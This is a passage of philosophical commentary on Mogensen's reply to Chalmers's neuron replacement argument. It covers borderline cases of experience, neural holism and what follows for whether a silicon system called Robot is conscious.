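The simplest way to reject the indeterminate middle cases is to say that experience can't be indeterminate. Mogensen thinks this comes close to begging the question. What counts as brain activity is obviously vague, so anyone who identifies experience with brain activity has good reason to expect borderline experiences. If Chalmers assumes there are none, he rules out his opponent's theory without argument.

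This criticism is fair if the only support for sharpness is a feeling that it must be true. It goes too far if there is an independent argument, such as Simon's argument from zombies. Defenders of a theory must reject at least one premise of any valid argument against it, and that doesn't make the argument circular. A biological theorist should answer an argument for sharpness on its merits, and we have seen ways to do so.

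Sharpness is also an awkward assumption for many defenders of silicon consciousness. Mogensen notes that almost every mainstream theory of the physical basis of consciousness, including functionalist theories, implies borderline cases. The assumption suits some dualists better, including the strong dualists who, as Perkins argues, cannot allow borderline consciousness. But if the argument works only for people who already accept sharpness, it will persuade far fewer of those who identify experience with brain activity.

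Mogensen acknowledges, however, that one can reject holism without begging the question against biological theories. A critic who wants to challenge his reply without begging that question should therefore concentrate on the visual neurons.

### What exactly follows

If there can be borderline cases of experience and neural holism is true, experience can end along the series without fading or suddenly disappearing. Someone can then deny that Robot is conscious without accepting a large loss at any step or a subject who is badly wrong about his experience. If the border is exact but hidden, experience can end only by fading or suddenly disappearing, but the sudden end of a vivid experience becomes easier to accept for anyone who already identifies experience with brain activity.

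None of this is evidence that Robot is unconscious. Mogensen supposes, without arguing for it, that experience requires neurons, and shows how the series could then go. If functional organization is enough for experience, all the systems in the series have E, and the vagueness of "neural" makes no difference.

In the 2024 version of his paper, Mogensen concluded that we should become less confident that systems made of very different materials can be conscious. The abstract of the 2025 version does not include this claim. The conclusion is reasonable for people whose confidence came from Chalmers's argument. If you started out undecided about Robot and the argument made you 90 per cent confident that it was conscious, discovering a gap in the argument should move you back towards 50 per cent, but it gives you no reason to go below that.

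Other reasons for believing in silicon consciousness are unaffected. Schwitzgebel, for example, rejects the neuron replacement argument but accepts a similar conclusion. He thinks the universe probably contains many intelligent species with bodies very unlike ours, and that we would have to be remarkably lucky to be among the few made of the right material for consciousness.
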